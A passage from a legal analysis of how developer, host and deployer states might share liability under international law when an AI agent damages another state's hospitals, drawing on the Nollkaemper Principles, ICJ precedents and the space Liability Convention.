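Failures to act are harder than bombings to classify as concurrent or cumulative. In 2011 a boat carrying 72 people ran out of fuel off Libya and drifted for about two weeks, and only 11 people were alive when it washed ashore. Nollkaemper and colleagues suggest that Italy and Malta, which received distress signals and had boats in the area, made concurrent contributions by not attempting a rescue. But the passengers would have lived if either state had rescued them, so both failures were necessary and the contributions look cumulative. The contributions of A and C look cumulative too, since either regulator could have prevented the whole loss.

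The label affects whether a state that has paid in full can recover money from the others. Principle 12 gives it a right of recourse, but Nollkaemper and colleagues note that a concurrent contributor may be unable to use that right, because its conduct alone would have caused the whole injury. If a court followed the reasoning about the boat and called A and C concurrent, the one that paid V might recover nothing from the other. Nollkaemper and colleagues also mention the opposite argument, that equally guilty states should share the cost, which is the better answer for two careless regulators.

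The main rule, in Principle 10, is that each state that shares responsibility must make full reparation for the indivisible injury unless its contribution was negligible. Principle 11 applies this rule to the different forms of reparation. If B's data centre held copies of records that the agent had deleted from V's hospitals, B would have to return them, and A and C would have to press B to do so. All three would owe money for whatever B could not restore. Under Principle 14, V may claim against any or all of them.

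Nollkaemper and colleagues give two main reasons for the rule. Victims have few international courts open to them and may be able to bring a claim against only one of the wrongdoers. The prospect of owing the whole sum also encourages states to agree on their shares in advance. Nollkaemper and colleagues think this may be one reason why the European Union attaches declarations to some treaties, setting out which matters are its responsibility and which are its member states'. A and C could similarly agree which of their regulators must check an agent's network access before anybody deploys it.

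### Is this law or a proposal?

Nollkaemper and colleagues describe their Principles as interpretations of existing rules, and they deliberately do not separate what the law already requires from what they think it should require. This makes the Principles hard for V to rely on. Nollkaemper himself is cautious about their status, writing in *Change in the Law of International Responsibility* (2022) that it is uncertain whether such developments belong to international law or are "just scholarly constructions".

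The *European Journal of International Law* published both the Principles and several critical responses. Vladyslav Lanovoy subtitled his "Too Much or Too Little?", which describes the range of complaints quite well.

Gasbarri (2020), in *On the benefit of reinventing the wheel*, thinks the Principles add complexity without benefit. The Commission treated injury as relevant mainly to what a state owes after a breach, whereas the Principles make injury part of the definition of shared responsibility. Suppose A and C were both careless but V's engineers stopped the agent before it did any damage. V could still complain of two breaches under the Commission's Articles, but A and C would not share responsibility under the Principles. The drafters reply that they were writing about compensation, and that a breach without damage leaves nothing to compensate. They also accept that such states would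 still answer for their breaches under the ordinary rules. The objection is sound as a point about definitions, but the difference would not reduce V's compensation.

Murray (2021), in *Liability In Solidum in the Law of International Responsibility*, points out that the Principles draw heavily on national law, despite the usual warnings against such borrowing. International courts usually cannot order every wrongdoer to appear or seize the property of one that refuses to contribute, as national courts can. Nollkaemper and colleagues say that they did not import the national doctrine and share only its purpose of giving the victim the best chance of full payment. But letting a victim collect everything from one wrongdoer is fair to that wrongdoer only if it can, in practice, recover the others' shares from them. In a British case about the debts of an organisation with 23 member states, Lord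 Templeman wrote that joint liability without contribution between the states would be "devoid of logic and justice".

### What courts have ordered

In October 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters in the Corfu Channel, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, though the International Law Commission later wrote that it appeared to be Yugoslavia. In 1949 the Court ordered Albania to pay 843,947 pounds, the full amount Britain had claimed, with no deduction for others' part in the harm. For more than four decades Albania refused to pay. In the 1990s it settled for 2 million dollars, less than the award was worth in 1949.

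*Corfu Channel* is the best precedent for V, but the Court did not explain why Albania owed the whole sum, since nobody had argued that it should owe less because another state laid the mines.

The United States later argued before the Court that in all civilised countries a victim may sue any one of several joint wrongdoers and collect the full amount. In that 1958 case it was suing Bulgaria, whose fighters had shot down an Israeli airliner with Americans on board, but it dropped the case before the Court could rule. A state that suffered damage from an American AI agent could cite that pleading against the United States. It could also cite Judge Simma, who surveyed national laws in a separate opinion in 2003 and concluded that joint and several liability was a general principle of law.

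The Court came closest to the question in Nauru's case against Australia. Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom had jointly held the trusteeship over Nauru, a small Pacific island, and Australia had run it for all three. Mining for phosphate, a fertiliser ingredient, had ruined much of the land before Nauru became independent in 1968. Nauru sued only Australia, which objected that the claim concerned all three states. In 1992 the Court allowed the case to proceed, but expressly left open whether Australia would owe compensation for all of the damage or only part.

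Australia settled in 1993 for 107 million Australian dollars, part of it in instalments over 20 years, without accepting legal responsibility. Britain and New Zealand then agreed to contribute 12 million each. That left Australia paying 83 million, or about 78 per cent, rather than the third it would have paid under an equal split. The settlement shows that one state can pay the victim and then collect from its partners. But the three governments were friendly and had run the island together, and A and C may have no such relationship.

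The most useful recent judgment for both sides is the Court's 2022 decision on what Uganda owed the Democratic Republic of the Congo for invading and occupying Congolese territory from 1998. Congo had claimed more than 11 billion dollars. The Court awarded 325 million, with 225 million for harm to people, 40 million for damage to property and 60 million for damage to natural resources. Rwandan forces and armed groups had also done great damage. The Court said that when several actors cause damage, one of them may have to repair all of it in some situations, while in others each should bear part. It gave no general test for telling these situations apart.

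The Court was more specific about Ituri, a district that Uganda had occupied. An occupying power must prevent violence by others in the area it controls, so the Court put the burden on Uganda to show that a particular injury there had *not* resulted from its failure to do so. V would like to apply this rule to B, but a government does not control a private data centre the way an army controls occupied territory. Ugandan and Rwandan troops had fought each other in the city of Kisangani. The Court awarded lump sums for whole categories of damage and did not state a percentage for Rwanda's share.

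Other courts have divided compensation between the states at fault. After Belgium sent an Afghan asylum seeker back to Greece, where he was detained in degrading conditions and then left destitute, the European Court of Human Rights ordered Belgium to pay him 24,900 euros for his suffering and Greece 1,000. Since both states were before the court, it could set separate sums and still compensate him in full.

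In 1995 Dutch peacekeepers did not let about 350 men stay in their compound at Srebrenica, and Bosnian Serb forces killed them. A Dutch district court held the Netherlands fully liable in 2014. An appeal court reduced this to 30 per cent, its estimate of the chance that the men would have survived if they had been allowed to stay, and in 2019 the supreme court put the chance at 10 per cent. Nollkaemper and colleagues say that this method comes from Dutch law and has no equivalent in international law. They would treat the deaths as an indivisible injury. If an international tribunal did adopt the method, and found only a 60 per cent chance that a careful regulator in A would have stopped the agent, A would owe V 540 million dollars instead of 900 million.

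Cooperation between governments does not by itself make them jointly liable. After migrants repeatedly broke into the Channel Tunnel terminal on the French side, the tunnel's operators sued France and Britain, arguing that the two states were jointly and severally liable because they had to cooperate on security. In 2007 the tribunal rejected that argument but held both states responsible for failing to keep order. The parties later settled for an undisclosed sum. Similarly, a shared safety standard for AI agents would not by itself make A liable for C's failures.

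Climate change has far more contributors than any of these disputes, but the International Court of Justice said in its 2025 advisory opinion that the ordinary rules can still deal with it. An injured state may hold any wrongdoing state responsible without suing all the others, and scientists can estimate each state's contribution to global emissions. The injured state must show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and its damage. The Court said this link is weaker than for local pollution but not impossible to prove. It did not decide whether one large emitter could owe the whole sum.

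V's claim is easier than a climate claim because it involves one agent and three identifiable decisions. The opinion would matter more if the damage built up slowly from many sources. For example, if thousands of agents from dozens of countries swamped V's courts with fabricated claims, V would have to link some of the damage to each state it sued.

### Does B owe 900 million dollars or 300 million?

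A and C are the straightforward part of the running case, since each owes the full 900 million dollars.

V could argue that B owes 900 million too. Nollkaemper and colleagues call an injury divisible when a factual test can distinguish the contributions to it, as when one wrongful act was both necessary and sufficient for a particular injury. No single act was necessary and sufficient for any part of V's loss, because A and C both contributed to all of it. V would say that the attack therefore caused one indivisible injury, that B contributed to it by ignoring the warning, and that Principle 10 makes B liable for the whole.

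This argument should fail. The Principles define a contribution as a causal relationship between conduct and injury, and B's silence cannot have caused the 600 million dollars of damage that came before the warning. Albania's position was different because it failed to warn the ships before any of them hit a mine. The sensible reading is that there were two injuries. A and C share responsibility for the first 600 million, and all three states share it for the last 300 million. If B needed time to react, as in the earlier example, the most it can owe falls to 200 million.

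The division depends on whether each system failed before or after the warning. If V's hospitals could not tell, B would have to show which damage it did not cause, at least if the tribunal followed the *Zafiro* reasoning. A host government therefore has a good reason to require data centres to keep precise logs.

The table compares the two positions, in millions of dollars. The middle column uses the equal split worked out earlier.

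| States V proves were at fault | V collects if each owes only its share | V collects if each owes all the loss it helped to cause |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 900 | 900 |
| B and C | 500 | 900 |
| C only | 400 | 900 |
| B only | 100 | 300 |

The stricter rule helps V only when V lacks proof against one of the states at fault, and then another state bears the cost. Suppose V cannot get A's file and collects 900 million dollars from C. On the same equal split, C could recover 100 million from B and 400 million from A. But to recover from A, C needs the file that V could not get, because Principle 12 requires the state seeking recourse to justify its claim. If A keeps the file secret, C recovers only B's share and bears 800 million dollars of a loss that A could equally well have prevented.

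That is harsh on C, but it is better than leaving V to pay, because V did nothing careless and C did. C may also have more influence than V over A, especially if the regulators in A and C work together or C's firms buy a lot of A's software.

### When is a contribution negligible?

Under the Principles, a state whose contribution was negligible may owe only the part of the sum that reflects its role. Nollkaemper and colleagues give the example of minor logistical support for a major military operation. They do not set a percentage, and the decision depends on the circumstances, including how foreseeable the harm was and how serious the fault was.

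B might invoke this exception if a tribunal treated the whole 900 million dollars as one injury. Few judges would call B's part negligible, though, because 300 million is a third of the total and hospitals lost power while officials ignored a message. Once the tribunal separates the last 300 million, the exception helps B even less, because that loss would not have happened if B had acted.

The exception is more likely to help states that played only a minor part in the harm. For example, a fourth government might have carelessly approved one of the many data sets on which A's company trained the agent. If the data had made the agent very slightly more likely to ignore instructions, it would make little sense for that government to owe 900 million dollars.

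A small share is not automatically negligible. In the Urgenda case, the Dutch supreme court rejected the government's argument that its greenhouse gas emissions were too small to matter. That ruling concerned the government's duty to cut emissions, so it only indirectly supports making a small contributor pay for damage.

### Is it fair to pursue the richest state?

V would sue whichever state was richest and easiest to bring before a court, which might not be the state most at fault. If C were poor and A rich, V would claim the full 900 million dollars from A even if C's decision had been much worse.

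This rule has a good defence in a case with one victim. A pays only if its own government was at fault, and only for harm that its own care would have prevented. A can then claim from C, and if C has no money, either a careless government or an innocent victim must bear the loss.

The case for this rule is weaker for a popular model. Companies in a hundred countries might deploy the same agent, and some of their regulators will be careless. If A approved the agent after a failed test, that one mistake could make A liable for the full loss in every incident that the tested fault helped to cause, while each deployer's state would be involved only in its own incidents. A might reasonably demand a limit on its liability, or refuse to accept the jurisdiction of any court that could hear such claims. The rule also favours states that avoid courts' jurisdiction, since a victim will collect from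 whichever state at fault it can sue.

Chimni (2020), in *The articles on state responsibility and the guiding principles of shared responsibility*, argues that the Principles inherited the faults of the Commission's Articles. In Chimni's view, they overlook the close ties between states and corporations, fail to address the shared responsibility of multinational companies, and ignore special and differential treatment, the idea that international law should ask less of poorer states. In the running case, the company that built the agent and earned money from it is left out when the bill is divided, while a poor host state could owe 300 million dollars.

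The duty of care already takes a state's means into account, and the Principles leave open the possibility that companies share responsibility. But neither point helps B if it is poor and has ignored a clear warning. It then owes exactly what a rich state would. A tribunal could consider B's poverty when A or C sought recourse, since Nollkaemper and colleagues list reasonableness among the relevant factors. V could still demand the full 300 million from B first.

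## Every state in the chain pays without proof of fault, as with space launches

Under the stricter rule, V must still prove that at least one government was careless to collect anything. Space law does not require that proof for damage on the ground. If a satellite falls on a foreign town, the states that took part in launching it must pay, however careful they were. A similar treaty for AI would make A, B and C each liable to V for the full 900 million dollars once V showed that the agent had caused the loss.

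The model for such a treaty is the 1972 *Convention on International Liability for Damage Caused by Space Objects* (the Liability Convention). The United States, Russia and China are all parties, but governments have invoked it only once in more than fifty years (Perry, 2026, *To Boldly Go Where No Law Has Gone Before*).

### The rules for falling and colliding satellites

Article I defines damage as death, injury or other harm to health, and loss of or damage to property. A launching state is one that launches a space object or procures its launch, or one from whose territory or facility the object is launched. Pedrazzi (2008), in *Outer Space, Liability for Damage*, divides launching states into four kinds: the one that carries out the launch, the one that pays for it, the one where it takes place, and the one that owns or runs the launch site. One satellite can have several launching states.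 Perry notes that if Germany and France build a satellite and launch it from Kazakhstan, all three countries qualify.

For damage on the ground or to an aircraft in flight, Article II makes a launching state "absolutely liable". The victim has to show only the damage, its cause and which state launched the object. The only defence, in Article VI, is that the claimant state, or people it represents, caused some or all of the damage intentionally or through gross negligence. A treaty with the same wording would not let A pay less merely because V's hospitals had been slow to install security updates. The defence is unavailable if the launching state's own activity broke international law.

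In orbit, by contrast, Article III makes a state pay for damaging another state's satellite only if it, or people for whom it is responsible, were at fault. The space lawyer von der Dunk (2025), in *Technology and the Unique Challenges of Applying Law*, says the rules differ because some victims can find out more than others. States that operate satellites have roughly equal technology, whereas a state hit by falling debris may be unable to work out what went wrong. V is in much the same position because it cannot examine A's model.

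If satellites from two states collide and the wreckage harms a third state, Article IV makes those two states jointly and severally liable to it. They then divide the cost according to their fault, or equally if nobody can establish each one's share of the fault. Article V also makes the participants in a joint launch jointly and severally liable. A state that has paid can claim from the others, including the state that provided the territory or launch site. The participants may agree on their shares in advance, but the victim can still claim the full amount from any of them. The 2020 Principles would give victims a similar right, but only against states at fault.

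Only states can bring claims. The injured state must present its claim through diplomatic channels within a year of the damage, or within a year of when it identified the launching state or reasonably should have. It does not have to try the launching state's courts first, and it can revise the sum until a year after it knows the full extent of the damage. If the governments do not settle within a year of receiving the documents, either can call for a three-member Claims Commission, which has a year to decide. Allowing for the time to appoint members, V could wait about two and a half years for a decision. The decision binds the parties only if they agreed to be bound, and no state has ever set up such a commission.

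### Why governments answer for private rockets

Article VI of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for "national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a company carries them out. States must authorise their companies' activities in space and keep supervising them. Pedrazzi describes this as a Cold War compromise. The Soviet Union wanted to ban private activity in space and the United States wanted to allow it, so they agreed that companies could take part if governments took responsibility for them.

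On the prevailing reading of Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, whatever a private company does in space automatically counts as the conduct of its state. This is a large exception to the ordinary rule that a company's conduct is not its state's. Pedrazzi has defended a narrower reading, under which a state answers only for its own authorisation and supervision and is not responsible if it did both properly. That is close to the duty of care that already applies to A, B and C, so V would need an AI treaty to adopt the prevailing reading.

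von der Dunk points out that the drafters assumed that only states would have the technology for space flight, so that expert public agencies could control less expert companies. He doubts that this is still true now that private American space companies employ so many of the best engineers. In AI the imbalance is there from the start, since A's regulator almost certainly understands the agent less well than the company that trained it. That is a reason to expect imperfect supervision. It does not settle who should pay when supervision fails, and V understands the agent even less than A's regulator does.

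### A nuclear satellite falls on Canada

On 24 January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet military satellite with a nuclear reactor on board, broke up over Canada and scattered radioactive debris across the Northwest Territories, Alberta and Saskatchewan. The Canadian armed forces and nuclear regulator searched for fragments until October. Some were radioactive enough to kill a person, though none did. This complicated Canada's claim, because the Liability Convention covers harm to people and property, and Canada's loss was mostly the cost of cleaning up.

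*Settlement of Claim between Canada and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1981), a page from Japan's space agency, JAXA, reproduces Canada's statement of claim. Canada argued that the debris had made part of its territory unfit for use and that this was damage to property under the Convention. It also relied on the violation of its sovereignty and on Article VII of the Outer Space Treaty, which sets out launching states' liability in general terms. It further argued that absolute liability for very dangerous activities had become a general principle of law.

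The last argument would appeal to V because it would not need a treaty on AI. But the Soviet Union never accepted it in the settlement, and one government's claim is weak support for a rule binding every state. Schwartz and Berlin (1982), in *After the Fall*, thought Canada's claim that the satellite's mere entry violated its sovereignty was extremely weak. V would probably do no better by arguing that the agent's mere entry into its networks entitled it to compensation.

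The search cost nearly 14 million Canadian dollars. Canada claimed 6,041,174.70, because it left out staff and equipment it would have paid for anyway and did not charge for the help it received from the United States. It presented the claim one day before the one-year limit. After three rounds of talks in 1980, the Soviet Union agreed in April 1981 to pay 3 million, about half the claim and a fifth of the total cost. The settlement does not mention the Convention, and the Soviet Union did not admit liability.

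So nobody has ruled on what the Convention covers, and V could not count on full payment from a powerful state. Still, Canada was paid a little over three years after the crash without having to show that a Soviet engineer or official had made a mistake. In 1992 the UN General Assembly declared, in a non-binding resolution, that compensation for accidents with nuclear-powered space objects should include search, recovery and clean-up costs, which had been in doubt. By analogy, V should be able to recover what it spends on finding the agent and removing it from its networks.

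### A collision in orbit

No state has ever paid compensation under the Convention's fault rule. On 10 February 2009 Iridium 33, a working communications satellite owned by an American company, collided with Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian military satellite, nearly 800 kilometres above Siberia, but neither government made a claim.

The Convention does not define fault. *Too-Close Encounters of the Third Party Kind* (von der Dunk, 2010) showed that, under an ordinary definition, the owner of the working satellite might oddly be the one at fault for the collision between Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251. The Russians could not steer Cosmos 2251, which had been out of control since about 1995, but Iridium could have moved its satellite if somebody had warned it. The United States had the best tracking network, but its public data predicted that the satellites would miss each other by 584 metres, with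 a possible error of several kilometres. According to The Space Review's *Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251 three years later*, neither side had enough evidence to prove fault.

Supporters of liability without fault could cite this as an example of what happens when victims must prove carelessness in a highly technical field. But it supports their case only modestly, because the stakes were low. Iridium had a spare satellite ready, and the satellite Russia lost was already defunct.

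### How governments pass the cost on

A government that must pay for its companies' accidents has a strong reason to find out what they are doing. States have responded with licensing laws, which commonly require companies to show that they can operate safely. Perry lists eight countries, including the United Kingdom, South Korea and the Netherlands, whose governments can recover from the operator what they have paid to foreign victims. Some countries also require insurance. In the United States, a licensed launch company must insure against the largest loss that is reasonably likely, and the government covers claims above that amount, up to a limit.

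These national recourse laws matter because the Convention itself makes only states liable. Perry thinks this is a serious flaw, since a company that never pays has little reason to be careful, and the laws only partly correct it. Many cap what the operator owes, often at the amount of the compulsory insurance. If A paid V $900 million and A's law capped the AI developer's contribution at $200 million, A's taxpayers would bear $700 million, and the developer would have little financial reason to prevent losses above the cap.

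Governments also control satellite sales, because a launching state remains liable after a satellite changes hands. Danish law allows the government to require the new owner to promise to reimburse it before it consents to the transfer. A could similarly require anyone who took over a model from A's company to promise to reimburse A. That would work for a sale to another laboratory, but not for a model that the company published for anyone to download.

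### Which states "launched" the agent?

B's role is the easiest to fit into the space-launch model. A data centre, like a launch site, supplies the land, power and equipment that the activity needs, and the host government can refuse permission to build either. But a launch site's operator knows about every launch, while B's data centre may run programs for thousands of customers at once, and B's government knows nothing about most of them. A launch site also cannot call a satellite back, whereas a data centre can switch the agent off at any moment. Treating B as a launch-site state therefore exaggerates what B knew before the warning and understates what it could do afterwards.

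Launch-site states can also take on risks that another government has refused. In January 2018 Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, launched four tiny satellites on an Indian government rocket. The American regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), had already dismissed its application for permission to communicate with them, according to *FCC Fines Swarm $900,000 for Unauthorized Smallsat Launch*. India became a launching state for satellites that the FCC had not approved. Swarm agreed to pay a 900,000-dollar penalty over five years. Via Satellite (2019) reported that one FCC commissioner thought this was probably too small to deter others. B could be in India's position if A's regulator rejected a model and the company ran it on B's servers anyway.

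C's firm resembles a satellite owner that pays a foreign launch service. It chose the agent's task, paid for the agent to run and decided what the agent could access. But the Convention refers to a *state* that procures a launch, and C's government did not buy the agent's services.

The same problem arose with Iridium 33. A private American company bought the launch, and Russia carried it out from Baikonur, a Russian-run site in Kazakhstan. Von der Dunk concluded that Russia and Kazakhstan were clearly launching states, and that the United States could probably deny being one because it had not bought, licensed or registered the launch. The Secure World Foundation (2012), which works on the safe use of space, called the question unclear. Von der Dunk also argued that the Convention did not apply to the collision if Russia was a launching state of both satellites.

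Many lawyers close the gap by using Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty to treat a company's launch or purchase as the act of its home state. No equivalent article exists for AI. Under the Liability Convention, the state whose territory is used for a launch is liable no matter who carries it out. If an AI treaty copied that convention's definition, B would be the only state sure to owe V anything, even though B's officials did nothing wrong until $600 million of the damage had occurred.

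A is the hardest state to fit into this scheme. The Convention has no category for a state where a company only built the satellite, so building the agent would not make A liable. V could reply that the model's release, which A's regulator approved, was the launch. That would make A liable, but C might then escape liability because its firm would be like a company that buys a satellite already in orbit.

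The Netherlands has used a defence of this kind. In a July 2003 note circulated by the United Nations (2003), it denied being the launching state or state of registry of two satellites belonging to New Skies Satellites, a company registered in the Netherlands. It did so because people outside Dutch jurisdiction and control had launched the satellites and positioned them in orbit before delivering them to the company. Victims could still claim against the original launching states, but those states were liable for satellites that a company in another country now controlled.

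A definition based on the word "launch" would thus let A, B and C dispute what the launch was. Drafters could avoid this by naming three activities (releasing, hosting and deploying a model) and stating that a government answers for companies that do any of them under its jurisdiction.

### What A, B and C would owe

Under such a treaty, V could demand 900 million dollars from any of the three states. V would have to prove only its loss, the agent's part in causing it, and where the developer, servers and deployer were based.

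The table shows how much V could collect, in millions of dollars, using the earlier equal split in the first column of figures.

| What V can prove about the governments | Each pays only its own share | Each state at fault owes the whole | Every state in the chain owes the whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C were careless | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Only C was careless | 400 | 900 | 900 |
| Only B was careless | 100 | 300 | 900 |
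| Nobody was careless | 0 | 0 | 900 |

The change is greatest for B, which now also owes the 600 million dollars of damage done before the warning, simply because the servers were on its territory.

B could recover much of this from A and C, but the amount would depend on how the treaty divided the cost. Article V of the Liability Convention leaves the division to agreement between the launching states and sets no default. Drafters could borrow Article IV's collision rule, which divides the cost by fault, or equally if the degree of fault cannot be established. With full evidence, the earlier method gives 400 million dollars each to A and C and 100 million to B. If A withheld its file and the tribunal could not compare the faults, each state would owe 300 million. Withholding the file would therefore save A 100 million and cost B another 200 million.

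A sensible treaty would therefore presume fault against a state that withholds its records. Even without that presumption, C would be better off than under the stricter rule, where A's secrecy could leave C bearing 800 million dollars. The states would still argue about secret files, but V would already have been compensated.

### The case for dropping fault

Under this rule, V does not need evidence from inside A's laboratories, which it cannot see. Under a duty of care, a government that never requires safety tests leaves less evidence against itself. This rule removes that incentive to avoid testing. Because A must pay whether or not it knew of the danger, it has a reason to learn which models are likely to cause expensive accidents. The spread of space licensing laws suggests that governments respond this way, although security and commercial interests also encouraged those laws.

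Supporters of strict liability for AI companies make a similar argument about secrecy. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, has published a model bill for American state legislatures, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). The bill would make developers of the most powerful models strictly liable for catastrophic harm because it treats their work as ultra-hazardous. In its summary of the bill (2026), the institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the relevant choices are "locked inside a few frontier AI developers' labs". The law professor Gabriel Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares developing frontier AI with blasting dynamite or keeping a tiger, where American law makes people pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful.

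Both proposals would make A's company pay, not A. Nobody appears to have published a proposal to copy the launching-state rule for AI, so applying it to A, B and C is an analogy. When space lawyers write about AI, they mainly discuss AI in spacecraft. Li (2025), in *Autonomizing Outer Space*, discusses how to update the Liability Convention for it, and the International Institute of Space Law's *Report of the Working Group on Legal Aspects of AI in Space* (2024) discusses similar questions. Tran looks for international models for AI harm, but draws on the rules for nuclear power, vaccines, finance and the environment.

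### Launches are rare and AI runs are not

Governments accepted absolute liability for space launches, and it has cost them very little in compensation. Schwartz and Berlin cite a 1979 newspaper report of at least 45 cases in which debris from one country's rockets, missiles or satellites had turned up in another. The only known casualty had been a Cuban cow. The Soviet payment to Canada is still the only one to follow a claim under the Convention. The states with the largest AI industries could expect far more claims over AI, perhaps every year, so their acceptance of the space rule is weak evidence that they would sign a similar one for AI.

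Identifying the responsible state is also easier for space objects. The Soviet Union had reported the launch of Cosmos 954 to the United Nations, one fragment had Cyrillic lettering, and Soviet officials confirmed where the debris came from. A separate convention requires launching states to register what they launch. After an AI incident, V might see only commands from a network address in B. It would then need the data centre's records to find the customer, and the customer's records to find the model. An agent may also run on servers in several countries during one task, so V would have to identify several Host states.

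There are far too many AI runs for a register of all of them to be useful, but a register of the most capable models would be manageable because few companies can train them. Deployers could also be required to keep logs of agents that act on outside systems. A treaty could then apply only to those models and agents. Smaller models would stay under the duty of care, even though they can also damage a hospital.

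Because so many countries use AI, the victim's own state will often be part of the chain. If some of the agent's servers were in V, V would be both a Host state and the Injured state. A could then use von der Dunk's argument about Russia and the satellite collision, that the Convention was not meant for claims between states on the same side of a launch. The Convention also excludes foreigners who take part in operating the space object, and a hospital in V that hired the agent might be excluded in a similar way. An AI treaty would have to let V claim for people who had no part in the agent's use, and reduce V's claim by a share for V's own role.

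A launching state remains liable even if somebody else seizes control of its satellite, so the same rule for AI would make A pay if criminals stole the model and used it against V. Perry objects that such rules overburden states that did nothing wrong. This objection is strongest for B, which may earn little from a data centre and know nothing about the agent. B could require the data centre's owner to insure against such claims and reimburse B, but if premiums were high, B might decide not to host foreign models at all.

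### Lost data and lost business

Even if A, B and C accepted liability, the Convention's definition of damage would leave out much of V's loss. The 500 million dollars of physical damage in the earlier breakdown fits the definition. Perry reads the Convention as excluding purely economic loss, so most of the 400 million for lost records and halted business does not fit unless a tribunal accepts that data are property or treats some of the lost business as a consequence of physical damage.

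The way the agent caused the damage might also be a problem. Pedrazzi thinks the drafters mainly had in mind the impact of a falling object or the contamination that follows, and considers it unsettled whether damage by other means, such as radio waves, would count. Commands that destroy a transformer over the internet are closer to radio waves than to a falling object.

The Australian incident of June 2026 would be an even harder case under the definition. Under a launching-state rule, Australia would not have had to prove fault by American officials. But copied statistics and file names are neither injury nor damaged property, so Australia could at most have relied on the 1992 declaration to claim the cost of its investigation and clean-up.

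Drafters could add the loss or corruption of data and the interruption of essential services to the definition of damage. Covering every kind of business loss would be riskier, because a brief failure in a widely used agent could stop work at thousands of firms in dozens of countries, and A, B and C would each be liable for the full losses.

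## One state answers for all

Under a launching-state rule, V would have to trace three companies to their home countries, and A, B and C would each have to plan for a bill of 900 million dollars. A treaty could avoid this by naming one of the three states in advance. V would send its whole claim to that state and give up its claims against the other two. The named state would pay V and then recover the others' shares. Lawyers call this *channelling*. Nuclear treaties channel claims to the company that operates the power plant, but a treaty could also channel them to a state.

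V could bring its claim against one state, without comparing three regulators or waiting while three governments blamed one another. The main difficulty is choosing that state, but once named, it would know that it would face every claim, so it could make recourse agreements with other governments and require its companies to insure before any harm occurred.

### The Developer state

State A is the natural first choice because no other government controls the training and testing. If A's regulator orders the developer to fix a fault, the fix reaches every customer of the developer's own service, in every country, whereas C's regulator can only restrict firms in C. In the running case, A's officials also had the results of the failed test. Because few countries have companies that can train leading models, victims would soon learn which governments to approach, and most of those governments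 could afford to pay.

But A cannot foresee or police every use of the agent abroad. One firm might use it to book flights and another to manage a power grid, and A's regulator would probably hear of neither. C's regulator permitted unrestricted network access. If A always pays first, C can attract business with permissive rules while A carries the risk. A's right of recourse corrects this only if A can collect from C.

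The objection is strongest when a developer publishes a model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model. Anyone can then copy the file, retrain the model to remove its safeguards and run it on private machines. The company cannot recall the copies or see how people use them. A could have blocked publication, so it is fair to hold A responsible if it carelessly allowed it. It is much harder to justify making A pay, for years afterwards, for whatever strangers do with the file. A government facing such a bill might ban publication, and firms like the Southeast Asian one in Tran's example, which built its chatbot on a free model, would lose access to such models.

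### The Deployer state

C's firm chose the agent's task and connected the agent to the outside world, and C's regulator allowed it. The same model can be harmless in one job and dangerous in another, so the government that supervises the job can often see the danger most clearly. A's regulator would have to imagine every possible use, while C's had to consider only one.

However, C may be the poorest of the three states and know the least about the model. If the agent runs on servers in B, nobody in C ever holds a copy. C's regulator cannot retrain the agent and may not be able to inspect it, and the record of the failed test is in A's files. If 900 million dollars is a large part of C's annual budget, V could win its case and still not get its money. C could try to recover A's share from A, but it would again need A's secret file.

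Naming the Deployer state also fails completely when the victim and the deployer are in the same country. Suppose a hospital in V had hired the agent. V would be both the Injured state and the only state that owed compensation, so it could claim from nobody, even though A had approved a model that failed its test. This could happen often, because businesses everywhere use AI and will probably do most of their damage with it at home. Naming the developer's state causes the same problem only in the few countries that build leading models.

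### When the deployer is a government

The case for naming C is strongest when the deployer is C's own army or one of its ministries. The agent's conduct is then C's conduct, and V does not have to show that a regulator was careless. An act of state must still involve a human being's action or omission, and whose action or omission matters depends on how the system works.

If a soldier uses image-recognition software as an aid while also watching the target, the decision that matters is clearly the soldier's decision to fire. An air defence system in automatic mode fires at incoming missiles within seconds and leaves its operator almost no time to intervene, so the decision that matters is the one by commanders or officials to switch the system on and set its limits. Targeting software that makes recommendations but leaves approval to an officer falls in between. The officer formally decides,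 but may approve nearly all the recommendations if they arrive faster than anyone could check them. A court could then rely on the earlier decision to adopt the software.

All these people act for C, so C cannot avoid responsibility by showing that the operator had no real control. Somebody in C's government decided to use a system that left the operator without that control. A court also does not have to treat the software itself as C's agent, which would imply that a machine can be something like a legal person.

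V must still prove a breach. If C's army used the agent to attack V's hospitals in a war, V could rely on the rules that protect hospitals. If C's statistics office lost control of an agent in peacetime, V would have to argue that an unintended intrusion violates its sovereignty or that the office failed to take care, and neither argument is certain to succeed.

A government can also break the law before it uses a military system. Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties, when they develop or acquire a new weapon or method of warfare, to check whether international law would prohibit it. This arguably covers software that selects targets, even though the software is not itself a weapon. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but all states must respect the law of war and ensure that their forces do. If tests show that a system cannot tell a hospital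 from a barracks and the army keeps developing it for use in cities, the state may already be in breach, because a wrongful act does not require damage. V could not yet claim compensation, but if it was already at war with that state, it could demand that the state stop.

The same reasoning applies to a purchase. C's defence ministry must ask how a system works and test it, and the seller's secrecy about the design is no excuse. If A's defence ministry built the system, A is responsible for its own failures in building it. If A also handed it over knowing that C was using it unlawfully, A may be responsible for assisting C. C is the obvious state to pursue here, but holding C alone responsible would protect A from V's claim even when A's own officials had broken the law. Only C could then make A pay, and C might not want to sue a government that supplies its weapons.

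### The Host state

B has physical power over the machines. Its police can enter the data centre, and its government can order the operator to cut off a customer within hours. B would also be the easiest state for V to identify, because the harmful commands came from a network address there.

However, as under the launching-state rule, V could demand the full 900 million dollars from B even though B may have known nothing about the agent before V's warning. Customers of a data centre usually encrypt their data, and a government that inspected everything would be reading the confidential files of foreign firms. Evidence would be needed to establish what a host can detect without reading its customers' data. If servers are easy to move, a host government that faced such claims could lose data-centre business to a neighbour that had not joined the treaty.

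How much the Host state, B, finally pays therefore depends on recourse against A and C. On the equal split used earlier, B would be entitled to 800 million dollars from them. If they refused to pay, B would bear the full 900 million, even though it could have reduced the loss by at most 300 million.

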